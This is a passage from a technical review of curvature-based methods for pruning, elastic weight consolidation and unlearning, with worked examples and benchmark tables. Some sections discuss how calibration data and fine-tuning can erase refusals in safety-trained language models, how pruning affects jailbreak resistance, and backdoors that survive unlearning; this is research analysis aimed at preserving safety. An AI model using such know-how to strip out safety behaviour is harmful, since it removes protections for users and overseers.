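In at least one comparison, choosing how much to prune from each layer helped more than better curvature. On ResNet-50, WoodFisher beat the layer-wise method of Dong and colleagues by up to about 3.5 points when both pruned every layer equally, and by up to 20 points when WoodFisher could choose how much to prune from each layer. Recomputing the inverse partway through pruning also helped. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the theory assumes the Hessian stays constant while the weights move to zero, which is a poor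 assumption for large deletions.

Retraining shrinks the differences further. When Singh and Alistarh pruned ResNet-50 gradually, with training between steps, WoodFisher reached 76.76 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent sparsity, against 76.59 for pruning by weight size. At 98 per cent sparsity the figures were 65.55 and 64.28. Molchanov and colleagues also found that more training between deletions greatly improved even random pruning on ImageNet. A good result after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the saliencies were accurate.

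### Diagonal and full matrices in language models

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that developers often prune it in one step. The best-known second-order method is *SparseGPT* (2023), which applies the layer-wise form of Optimal Brain Surgeon to models with up to 176 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model. If X holds a layer's inputs on that text, with one column per token, the curvature for each output unit is proportional to XXᵀ. With damping, the saliency of a weight w on input j is proportional to

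w²/[(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by ‖Xⱼ‖, the length of row j of X. The jth diagonal entry of XXᵀ is ‖Xⱼ‖², so if the off-diagonal entries and λ were zero, SparseGPT's saliency would be w²‖Xⱼ‖², which is the square of Wanda's score and gives the same ranking. Wanda is therefore Optimal Brain Damage applied to the layer-wise error. Unlike SparseGPT, it doesn't correct the surviving weights.

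*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* reports that at 50 per cent sparsity Wanda performs on par with SparseGPT by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The results on image networks suggested that Wanda would do much worse. For LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 5.68 before pruning, 7.26 after Wanda and 17.29 after pruning by weight size alone. Most of the improvement over weight size therefore came from the diagonal, which measures how strongly each input varies.

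SparseGPT and Wanda begin to differ when there are more constraints on which weights can be removed. In 2:4 sparsity, a pattern that suits some hardware, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. With this pattern, SparseGPT did better on smaller models, such as 7-billion-parameter ones, and Wanda did better on LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-2-70B. A larger model may have enough spare weights that Wanda does little harm by ignoring interactions between weights.

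At 60 per cent sparsity, the full matrix has a clear advantage on at least one recent model. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with several sets of calibration data. SparseGPT's benchmark scores ranged from 39.99 with C4, a standard collection of web text, to 58.78 with a balanced mixture. Wanda's scores ranged from 34.01 to 38.45, so its best result was below SparseGPT's worst.

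The benefit of the full matrix also depends on the data. With C4, SparseGPT's lead over Wanda was between 1.5 and 6 points, but with the balanced mixture it was at least 20. Switching from C4 to the mixture improved SparseGPT by 18.8 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same switch made a difference of 23.9 points for SparseGPT and 13.9 for Wanda. A developer who uses only C4 could therefore conclude that the full matrix hardly matters.

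One possible reason is that SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to correct the surviving weights. In the two-weight example, the correction raises the second weight by 0.9 because the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. On text where they are uncorrelated, the corrected network's error is ½(1 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.91, while plain deletion still gives an error of 0.5. The correction therefore helps on text that resembles the calibration data but can increase the error on other text. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* suggests this explanation but cautions that the wider range of scores doesn't establish it.

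### Refusals and truthfulness after pruning

*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) reports that language model pruners calibrate by default on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4. C4 is web text and contains few requests that a model should refuse. A weight's saliency is an average over the calibration data, so a weight that matters only for rare inputs gets a low score.

Suppose a weight of 1 helps a model refuse dangerous requests, and its input is active, with a value of 1, on one token in a thousand, all in such requests. Its saliency is ½ × 0.001 = 0.0005. An ordinary weight of 0.1 whose input has a mean square of 1 has a saliency of 0.005, so the pruner deletes the refusal weight first. A more accurate Hessian would not change this, because deleting that weight really does have little effect on the average loss. If the calibration data contained enough dangerous requests for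 the input to be active on a tenth of tokens, the refusal weight's saliency would be 0.05, higher than the ordinary weight's.

The danger is realistic because safety training seems to rely on a small share of a model's neurons, according to research reviewed in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026). The choice of sample matters much less when the samples come from the same source. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) ranked parts of an image network by the true effect of deleting them, and the rankings from training and test images correlated at about 0.96. General web text and dangerous requests differ much more than those two sets of images do.

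Even a correct prediction of how pruning changes the loss is weak evidence about a specific behaviour. When Le Cun and colleagues removed a layer from a larger digit network, its squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer test digits than before. Conversely, a pruned language model can keep nearly the same perplexity but behave worse on the few prompts that matter for safety.

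Some evaluations find that pruning makes models less safe, but *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that moderate pruning with Wanda made three chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The tests covered 225 harmful tasks in five categories. This level of pruning did not reduce scores on standard benchmarks, and models that were safer to begin with benefited more. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruned models focus their attention more sharply and are more sensitive to the artificial wording of jailbreaks. If so, the improvement may not extend to plainly worded harmful requests.

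*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression, which includes pruning and storing weights at lower precision, can reduce the harmful text a model generates while worsening its treatment of some social groups. The effects on different groups diverged as compression increased. A single average safety score could hide such changes, so *UniComp* (2026) reports safety, truthfulness, robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness separately for each compressed model.

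Changing the calibration data can improve the abilities that the new data covers. In *UniComp*, replacing the default data with mathematics and science questions substantially improved the reasoning of pruned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But the same data sharply reduced the knowledge scores of models stored at lower precision, with one benchmark falling from 79.55 to 54.57. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* instead uses a mixture of C4 and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A mixture is also the more cautious choice for safety, because using only dangerous requests might protect refusals but weaken ordinary abilities.

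*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of calibration data on refusals. It prunes with Wanda twice, using one calibration set chosen for safety and one for general performance, and also prunes by weight size, which needs no data. The two Wanda models use the same form of curvature, so any difference between them must come from the data. But neither Wanda nor pruning by weight size uses a full curvature matrix, so the comparison can't show whether SparseGPT would preserve refusals better.

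The study also counts any answer without a common refusal phrase as a successful attack. Heavy pruning can make a model incoherent, and its nonsense would then be counted as harmful compliance. A person or another model has to read the answers to tell a loss of safety from a loss of ability.

A developer could separate the two causes by pruning four copies of one model to the same sparsity with SparseGPT and Wanda, calibrating each method once on web text alone and once on web text mixed with requests the model should refuse. If the mixture preserves refusals under both methods, calibrating on web text alone was the problem. If it preserves them only under SparseGPT, either the off-diagonal entries or the correction of surviving weights is responsible. A fifth run could show which, by removing the same weights as SparseGPT but skipping the correction. The test requests must differ from the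 calibration requests, because SparseGPT fits the surviving weights to the calibration text.

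## Protecting old skills with elastic weight consolidation

Further training can erase a behaviour just as pruning can. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent this by penalising changes to each weight in proportion to its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In tests on image classifiers, crude estimates of that diagonal worked nearly as well as exact ones, provided that researchers tuned the strength of the penalty to each estimate. Including interactions between weights helped more than computing the diagonal exactly, mainly because it left the network freer to learn the new task. These tests did not measure refusals, and the penalty could be far too weak to protect them in a model that refuses with great confidence.

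### Deriving the penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network learns task A and then task B. The probability of the parameters given both datasets satisfies

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second contains everything that task A's data imply about the parameters, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. After training on A, however, the parameters θ* are at a minimum of −log p(θ | A), so its slope there is zero and a second-order expansion gives

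−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½(θ − θ*)ᵀΛ(θ − θ*) + constant.

This treats p(θ | A) as a Gaussian distribution centred on θ*, where Λ is the inverse of its covariance matrix. Λ is the Hessian of task A's loss summed over its examples, apart from any contribution from weight decay. EWC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix and keeps only the diagonal, so training on task B minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

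The derivation also implies that λ should equal the number of examples in task A if F is an average over examples and L_B is a sum. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced this number with a tunable constant.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. It isn't damping, which EWC doesn't need because it never inverts the matrix. The closest equivalent to damping is a term that Huszár includes and EWC omits. If the original training used weight decay, this term adds the same constant to every λFᵢᵢ, so changing a weight is penalized even when its Fisher value is zero.

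Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Ordinary training on a new version destroyed performance on the old one. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the new version, while EWC let it learn the new version and retain the old one. The comparison with the equal penalty shows that the individual Fisher values carry useful information.

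They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total over ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games but scored lower than ten separately trained networks.

To find out why, they trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise scaled inversely to the Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the diagonal was informative about which weights mattered. They then restricted the noise to directions in which the Fisher matrix predicted no effect. This did as much damage as the inversely scaled noise, and they concluded that the estimate understated the importance of some weights. One possible reason is that the Fisher matrix only describes the effect of very small changes. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every sampled input, the weights feeding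 it have a Fisher value of zero, but a large enough change can switch the unit on.

### What the diagonal gets wrong

If the example matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) describes the old task's curvature, the diagonal penalty with λ = 1 is about half the correct size for the move (1, 1) and ten times the correct size for (1, −1).

Suppose the new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction and its minimum is at the end of one of these two moves. The table shows how far the weights move towards that minimum under the penalty, and how much the old loss rises.

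| New task's minimum | Penalty | Share of the move completed | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Full matrix | 34% | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | Diagonal | 50% | 0.48 |
| (1, −1) | Full matrix | 91% | 0.08 |
| (1, −1) | Diagonal | 50% | 0.03 |

The diagonal penalty permits twice as much forgetting as the full matrix in the first case and blocks nearly harmless learning in the second. Raising λ to 1.9 would correct the first case, but the weights would then complete only 34 per cent of the move to (1, −1), compared with 91 per cent under the full matrix. Tuning λ can therefore reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

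### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep the penalty centred on the weights after task A and add a second one centred on the weights after task B. Huszár shows that this counts task A twice. The weights after task B were already trained with the penalty for task A, so a penalty centred on them protects both tasks. The consistent version uses one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values summed over all earlier tasks.

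An example with one weight and three tasks shows the difference between a single penalty and separate penalties. Suppose the losses for tasks A, B and C each have a curvature of 1, with minima at 0, 1 and 2. Training on all three together gives a weight of 1. Training in sequence with λ = 1 gives 0 after task A and 0.5 after task B. Huszár's single penalty, which has strength 2 and is centred on 0.5, then gives 1 after task C, the same as joint training. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 give 0.83, the same as joint training with half of the total importance on task A, a sixth on task B and a third on task C.

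Huszár's version also needs less storage, because it keeps one set of weights and one running sum of Fisher values however many tasks there are. He notes that researchers who tune λ separately for each task may never notice the bias, since a larger λ for later tasks can offset it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their penalty is empirically valid.

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) compared the single penalty with separate penalties. Over 50 shuffled versions of MNIST, the single penalty kept accuracy higher, especially with a diagonal matrix. Over five image datasets, its accuracy with a diagonal matrix averaged 82.71 per cent, against 82.96 for separate penalties. The single penalty is correct in theory and saves memory, but it makes little practical difference for short sequences of tasks.

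### Five ways to compute the diagonal

The original paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher values, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found several methods in use and compared five:

- **Exact:** for every training example, compute the squared gradient for each possible label and weight it by the model's probability for that label.
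- **Exact on a subset:** do the same for 500 random examples.
- **Sampled label:** draw one label per example from the model's predictions and square that gradient.
- **Dataset label:** square the gradient for the label in the dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher.
- **Batched:** combine the gradients of 128 examples, using dataset labels, and square the result.

The batched method, which squares the combined gradient of a batch, is probably the most common, because two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it. It is easier than squaring each example's gradient because PyTorch, the standard software, returns only the combined gradient.

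Squaring the average gradient can give a very different number from averaging the squared gradients. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the average squared gradient is 1, but the average gradient is 0, and so is its square. Using the squared average would leave the weight unprotected even though both examples depend on it. Gradients normally cancel like this after training, because they add up to roughly zero across all examples at a minimum.

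Averaging over many batches reduces the error. If each batch of two draws its gradients at random from +1 and −1, half the batches contain equal gradients and give 1, while the other half give 0, so the average is 0.5, half the correct value. In general, if gradients are independent and average to zero, batches of b examples shrink every entry by a factor of about b. This preserves the relative importance of the weights on average, and a larger λ can compensate for the shrinkage. The estimate is also noisier, because 10,000 examples in batches of 128 yield only 78 squared values per weight.

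Van de Ven tested the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes. Each task had its own output layer, and the network used that task's layer at test time. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was a small ResNet-18. The table gives the accuracy at each method's best λ, averaged over all tasks and 30 runs.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
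|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled label | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Dataset label | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On Split MNIST the methods did equally well, but the best penalty strength λ was orders of magnitude larger for the batched method than for the exact one. This fits the argument above if the code averaged the gradients in each batch. Van de Ven's printed formula sums them instead, which would make the Fisher entries larger and the best λ smaller.

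On Split CIFAR-10, the exact method led the empirical Fisher by 1.6 percentage points. Van de Ven calls the differences between methods significant, but this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, so it could be chance. It is also small next to the benefit of any penalty, which was at least 13.7 points. It is clearer that the batched method saved no time, since computing the exact values on 500 examples took about as long and was at least as accurate on CIFAR-10.

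Van de Ven advises researchers to state how they computed the Fisher values and not to copy λ from another paper. A λ tuned for the exact method would leave the batched method with almost no penalty, so EWC would appear not to work.

### When the empirical Fisher misleads

Kunstner and colleagues give stronger evidence against the empirical Fisher, mostly from optimisation. They multiplied gradients by the inverse of either the Fisher or the empirical Fisher matrix and compared the resulting updates. On a linear regression with the Boston housing data, the two updates had almost opposite directions at some points in training. On a breast cancer dataset, the empirical Fisher update had the right direction, but its step size led to poor performance. On a third dataset, the empirical Fisher worked well.

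EWC can't fail in quite this way. It doesn't invert the matrix, and every entry on the diagonal is zero or positive. The penalty therefore never pushes a weight away from its old value, though it can still protect the wrong weights.

In a more relevant experiment, they fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points and compared the quadratic approximations that the Fisher and the empirical Fisher give at the minimum, which is how EWC uses them. The approximations agreed when the model's assumptions matched the data. When the assumptions were wrong, the empirical Fisher's approximation was badly distorted, even though the models classified at least 85 per cent of points correctly. The model with correct assumptions classified only 73 per cent correctly, because its two classes overlapped more. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is close to the Fisher.

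The empirical Fisher also shrinks when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, because the gradient on each example approaches zero. For squared error, it multiplies each example's contribution by the square of the residual, so a residual of 0.1 reduces that contribution to a hundredth of its correct value.

When a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability p, the example contributes p(1 − p) to the Fisher value of the model's raw score, but (1 − p)² to the empirical version. An uncertain example with p = 0.6 therefore contributes about 24 times as much to the Fisher as a well-learned one with p = 0.99 (0.24 against 0.0099), but 1,600 times as much to the empirical Fisher (0.16 against 0.0001). A larger λ can make up for the empirical Fisher's smaller values overall, but it doesn't change this ratio, so the empirical Fisher mostly protects the weights that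 affect the examples the model has learned least well.

This undermines a common defence of the empirical Fisher in EWC. Huszár, for example, justifies it by assuming that the model predicts the old task almost perfectly, but the empirical Fisher vanishes under that assumption. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling a label from the model avoids the problem without extra computation, and the two methods took equally long in van de Ven's experiments.

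### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested an even cheaper estimate. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight:

v ← 0.999v + 0.001 × (batch gradient)².

Using v as the Fisher diagonal requires no further gradients. It has the faults of the batched method and also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different. Since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, about two thirds of v comes from the last thousand steps. (The paper gives 10,000 steps, which appears to be a mistake.)

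Li and colleagues compared v with the usual estimate in six settings covering five applications. Higher scores are better in every row of the table. The fifth row gives the mean reciprocal rank of the best dataset, which would be 1 if a method always ranked that dataset first.

| Application | Adam's v | Usual estimate | No Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 58.0 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
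| Merging by gradient matching | 94.00 | 93.99 | 93.88 |
| Pruning 75% of weights | 63.9 | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| Predicting which dataset to train on first | 0.468 | 0.421 | 0.136 |
| EWC on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks | 75.30 | 75.96 | 61.82 |

The two estimates usually performed about equally well. The larger gap in the first row doesn't show that v is better, because the result depended on when Li and colleagues stopped training. When they merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last, the usual estimate scored higher, 59.0 to 55.1.

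The usual estimate in these tests is the empirical Fisher, so the results show that one crude estimate can replace another. They don't establish that either matches the exact Fisher. The EWC row also lacks a baseline that penalizes changes to every weight equally. That baseline would show how much of the 13-point benefit comes from the Fisher values and how much from staying near the old weights.

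EWC was the only application where the scale of v mattered, since the others depend only on relative values. When Li and colleagues used v in EWC with the λ tuned for the usual estimate, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.53 per cent, no better than without the penalty. Multiplying v by the number of examples in the dataset raised accuracy to 75.30 per cent. They found this factor by experiment and have no theory for it.

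*Fishers for Free?* says in its text that v does slightly better than the usual estimate on all three EWC benchmarks, but its results table shows v slightly behind on all three when the network is told which task it faces. In a harder version of the shuffled MNIST test, where the network also had to identify the task, v scored 29.64 per cent, compared with 48.25 for the usual estimate and 46.73 for no penalty. In some settings, then, a crude estimate can be much worse than no penalty at all.

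Two rival methods also use rough versions of the Fisher. Synaptic Intelligence scores a weight by its contribution during training, and Memory Aware Synapses estimates importance without labels. Benzing (2022), in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, shows that both approximate the square root of the Fisher values. The square root keeps the order of the weights but narrows the differences between them, so entries of 1 and 0.0001 become 1 and 0.01. In the comparison by Ritter and colleagues on five image datasets, Synaptic Intelligence averaged 77.21 per cent and EWC 82.96, but the two methods differ in more than the square root.

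### What interactions between weights add

Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal with K-FAC, which keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. Both versions approximate the same Fisher matrix, so comparing them isolates the effect of these interactions. They trained a small convolutional network on five datasets, one after another: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in different fonts), FashionMNIST, SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the final test accuracy on each.

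| Penalty | MNIST | notMNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, diagonal (EWC) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| Separate, K-FAC | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 | 85.32 |
| Single, diagonal | 96.48 | 93.41 | 88.09 | 81.79 | 53.80 | 82.71 |
| Single, K-FAC | 97.17 | 94.78 | 90.36 | 85.59 | 59.11 | 85.40 |

With separate penalties, K-FAC improved accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each of the first three datasets, but by about 6 points on SVHN and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with ordinary EWC retained the early tasks well but had trouble learning the later ones, as the two-weight example predicts. A diagonal penalty strong enough to protect the steep directions is much too strong in the flat ones, where the network could have learned the new task with little harm to the old one.

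On the sequence of 50 shuffled MNIST tasks, K-FAC kept average accuracy above 90 per cent, almost as high as when training on all the data at once. Its best λ was 3 rather than the theoretical 1, which means that the approximation underestimates how much the old tasks constrain the weights. This agrees with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiment with noise. Recomputing the curvature of every old task at the latest weights made no significant difference, so outdated curvature did not cause the underestimate.

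When Ritter and colleagues split MNIST into two tasks of five digits each, K-FAC helped much less, and tuning mattered more than the choice of matrix. An earlier study had reported just over 50 per cent accuracy for EWC on this problem, about what a network would score if it knew only one of the tasks. Ritter and colleagues got much better results from the same diagonal penalty by trying values of λ up to a million and adjusting the learning rate for each.

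Another way to account for interactions is to rotate the weights into the basis of K-FAC's eigenvectors, as *EigenDamage* does for pruning. *Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana and colleagues, 2018) does this by adding a fixed linear layer before and after each layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged. It then applies ordinary EWC to the rotated weights, which gives nearly the same penalty as EK-FAC.

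In one layer of a small MNIST network, the diagonal held 40.8 per cent of the Fisher matrix's energy (usually defined as the sum of its squared entries) before the rotation and 74.4 per cent after it. These percentages don't directly measure forgetting. In the two-weight example, the diagonal holds 55 per cent of the energy, but its penalty along (1, −1) is ten times too large. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on MNIST split into two tasks. Averaged over three runs, rotated EWC was more accurate than ordinary EWC at every λ they tried.

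A penalty can account for interactions between weights without using more memory than a diagonal. Wang et al. (2026), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the Fisher matrix of a diffusion model is approximately rank 1, meaning nearly all its curvature lies along one direction. Storing that direction takes one number per weight, as the diagonal does. In the two-weight example, the best rank-1 matrix gives the correct penalty of 1.9 for (1, 1) and a penalty of 0 instead of 0.1 for (1, −1). Combined with replay, which mixes generated examples of old tasks into the new training data, the rank-1 penalty nearly eliminated forgetting on MNIST and FashionMNIST and roughly halved it on ImageNet. The penalty would be a poor choice for a network whose curvature is spread over many directions, because it protects only one of them.

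Many methods still use the diagonal approximation. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) uses it for efficiency and leaves K-FAC to future work. Its optimiser inverts the Fisher matrix, so it needs damping and is more sensitive to errors in flat directions than EWC.

### Preserving safety training

A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model could treat the safety training as task A and the new data as task B. But the experiments above measured accuracy or game scores, not refusals, in image classifiers, Atari agents and a few small language models. Refusals differ from those skills in two ways that make the Fisher penalty less reliable.

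The first difference is that dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, so Fisher values computed on that text are a poor measure of how important weights are if they matter only for such requests. Calibration data in pruning has the same problem. The developer would need to compute the Fisher values on dangerous requests together with the model's refusals.

The second is confidence, because the EWC penalty can be far too small for answers the model is sure of. Suppose a model faces a two-class choice between refusing and complying with a dangerous request, and refuses with probability 0.999. The raw score for refusing is about 6.9, and its Fisher value is about 0.001. If fine-tuning lowers the score to 0, the model complies half the time and the loss on the refusal rises by 0.69. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is ½ × 0.001 × 6.9² ≈ 0.024, about 29 times smaller than that rise. The exact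 Hessian would give the same penalty, because the loss is almost flat around a confident answer and becomes steep only further away. The empirical Fisher value is about 0.000001, which makes the penalty 29,000 times too small.

Raising λ for the whole model would protect refusals more strongly, but it would also make the weights that the new task needs harder to change. A better option is to compute one set of Fisher values on refusals and another on ordinary text, each with its own λ. Both penalties are centred on the same weights, so Huszár's double counting does not arise.

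Computing the Fisher values exactly requires a gradient for every possible label, which is impractical for a language model because every token in the vocabulary is a label. Sampling one token from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate with only one gradient. K-FAC is also practical, particularly if the developer trains only small adapters. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies both diagonal and Kronecker-factored penalties to this kind of fine-tuning.

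Developers who still have their safety data could instead mix some of it into the new training data, which requires no curvature estimate. A Fisher penalty should therefore have to beat both that option and a penalty of equal strength on every weight. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each penalty, then measure how often models that perform equally well on the new task refuse new dangerous requests. Even a penalty that passed this test would only prevent accidental loss of refusals, because anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model without the penalty.

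## Deleting data from classifiers with Fisher and Newton updates

A developer may need to remove examples from a trained classifier because someone has withdrawn their data or an attacker has tampered with the training set. Retraining without these examples, called the forget set, can take as much computation as the original training. Faster methods use curvature to estimate the weights that retraining would have produced, or to weaken the weights that matter mainly for the forget set. The aim is a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained on only the remaining examples, the retain set. A single Newton step provably comes close to this for linear models with weight decay, but no comparable proof covers ordinary deep networks. Some common tests of deletion are also so weak that a model passes them before anything has been deleted.

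### The Newton step and its guarantee

Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the total loss over all n examples, including weight decay. The total gradient is zero there, so if the forget set contributes a gradient Δ, the retain set contributes −Δ. One Newton step on the retain set's loss gives

θ̂ + H_r⁻¹Δ,

where H_r is the Hessian of that loss. The influence function gives almost the same estimate but uses the Hessian of the full dataset. The difference is negligible for one example but not for a large forget set. In the simplest model, a single number fitted to data by squared error, the Newton step lands exactly on the mean of the retained data. The influence estimate covers 90 per cent of the distance if the forget set is a tenth of the data, and only 20 per cent if it is four fifths.

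In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) turned this step into a method with a guarantee. They make training random, so that deletion and retraining each produce a range of possible models. A method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set of models, the probability that deletion produces a model in the set is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times the probability that retraining does. With ε = 1, an observer who initially considers deletion and retraining equally likely can never become more than 73 per cent sure which one produced the model.

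Weights close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which each training example has its own feature. With weight decay, retraining without an example sets the weight of its feature to exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero weight shows that the example was in the data.

Adding a term bᵀθ to the training loss, where b is a random vector, can hide traces of the deleted data. For any weights θ, exactly one b would make them the minimum. If the Newton step slightly misses the retrained minimum, it leaves a small gradient on the retain set. The resulting weights are still the exact minimum for a slightly different b, so an observer who does not know b cannot tell them from retrained weights, provided that b varies much more than the leftover gradient. For ε = 1 and a failure probability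 of at most 1 in 10,000, a Gaussian b needs a standard deviation about 4.4 times the largest possible leftover gradient.

The proof has four requirements:

- The loss is convex and includes weight decay, so there is only one minimum and the curvature is positive in every direction.
- No single example can have an arbitrarily large gradient.
- The second derivative of the loss changes at a limited rate, so H_r stays accurate over the length of the step.
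- The developer included b when training the original model and trained it to the minimum, or very near it.

Logistic regression with weight decay can meet all four. The worst-case leftover gradient is proportional to 1/(ρ²n), where ρ is the strength of the weight decay, so halving ρ quadruples this gradient. For least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step is exact and b is unnecessary.

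Each deletion adds to the leftover gradient. The developer keeps a running total and retrains when the total exceeds a limit set by the size of b. On a million photographs of scenes, a linear classifier that allowed over 10,000 deletions before retraining was 83.3 per cent accurate, compared with 88.6 per cent for one that allowed none. A deletion took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds. Deleting unusual examples raises the total fastest, and *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that attackers can exploit this to slow certified unlearning by submitting strategically chosen data and then asking for its deletion.

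Guo and colleagues suggest that near-diagonal approximations might avoid the computation needed to invert H_r, but such approximations can leave a large gradient on the retain set. Take the example matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), a quadratic loss and Δ = (1, 0). The exact step leaves no gradient, while the diagonal step leaves (0, 0.9). Leaving the model unchanged would give a gradient of size 1, so the diagonal step uses up the budget 90 per cent as fast as doing nothing. A larger dataset would not help, because this error depends on how large the off-diagonal entries are relative to the diagonal, not on n.

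Even with an exact Hessian, deleting data may take more than one Newton step when a model has about as many parameters as examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that for logistic regression with weight decay, the error in the weights scales as p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two, where p is the number of parameters. If the numbers of parameters and examples both grow a hundredfold, the error after one step falls by a factor of 10 and the error after two steps by a factor of 1,000.

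### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

A deep network has many minima, so many solutions can fit the same b, and the argument that b hides the leftover gradient fails. A small leftover gradient is also no longer evidence that the weights are nearly right. In a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶, weights with a gradient of 0.001 can be 1,000 away from the minimum. In a convex model, weight decay prevents this by keeping the curvature in every direction above a fixed positive value.

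Guo and colleagues therefore apply their method only to a linear final layer, on top of a network already trained on public data. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier layers. If those layers also learned from the forget set, they need separate protection, such as differentially private training, which adds noise to limit any one example's effect. On photographs of house numbers at ε ≈ 0.1, combining private early layers with a certified final layer gave 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a fully private network. A developer who wants to remove a backdoor from an ordinary network can use neither approach, because the early layers may have learned to detect the trigger.

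### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, wanted a method for ordinary deep networks. They start from a Newton step with noise added afterwards:

θ − B⁻¹∇L_r(θ) + κB^(−1/4)z,

where L_r is the loss on the retain set, B is its Hessian, z is standard Gaussian noise and κ sets the noise level. The power of −1/4 comes from a trade-off. In a direction with curvature b, noise of variance s raises the loss on the retain set by ½bs. It also hides any remaining distance from the retrained weights, and what an observer could learn from that distance falls in proportion to 1/s. The best balance has s proportional to 1/√b, so the noise's standard deviation is proportional to b^(−1/4).

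When Golatkar and colleagues used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for B, it was too inaccurate for the Newton step but good enough for the noise. They therefore dropped the step, which left Fisher forgetting:

θ + κF^(−1/4)z.

Here F is the diagonal Fisher matrix on the retain set. Because of the fourth root, a poor approximation affects the noise less than it affects a Newton step. In the example matrix, the diagonal overstates the curvature along (1, −1) by a factor of ten, so a Newton step in that direction would be ten times too short, but the noise would be only 44 per cent too small.

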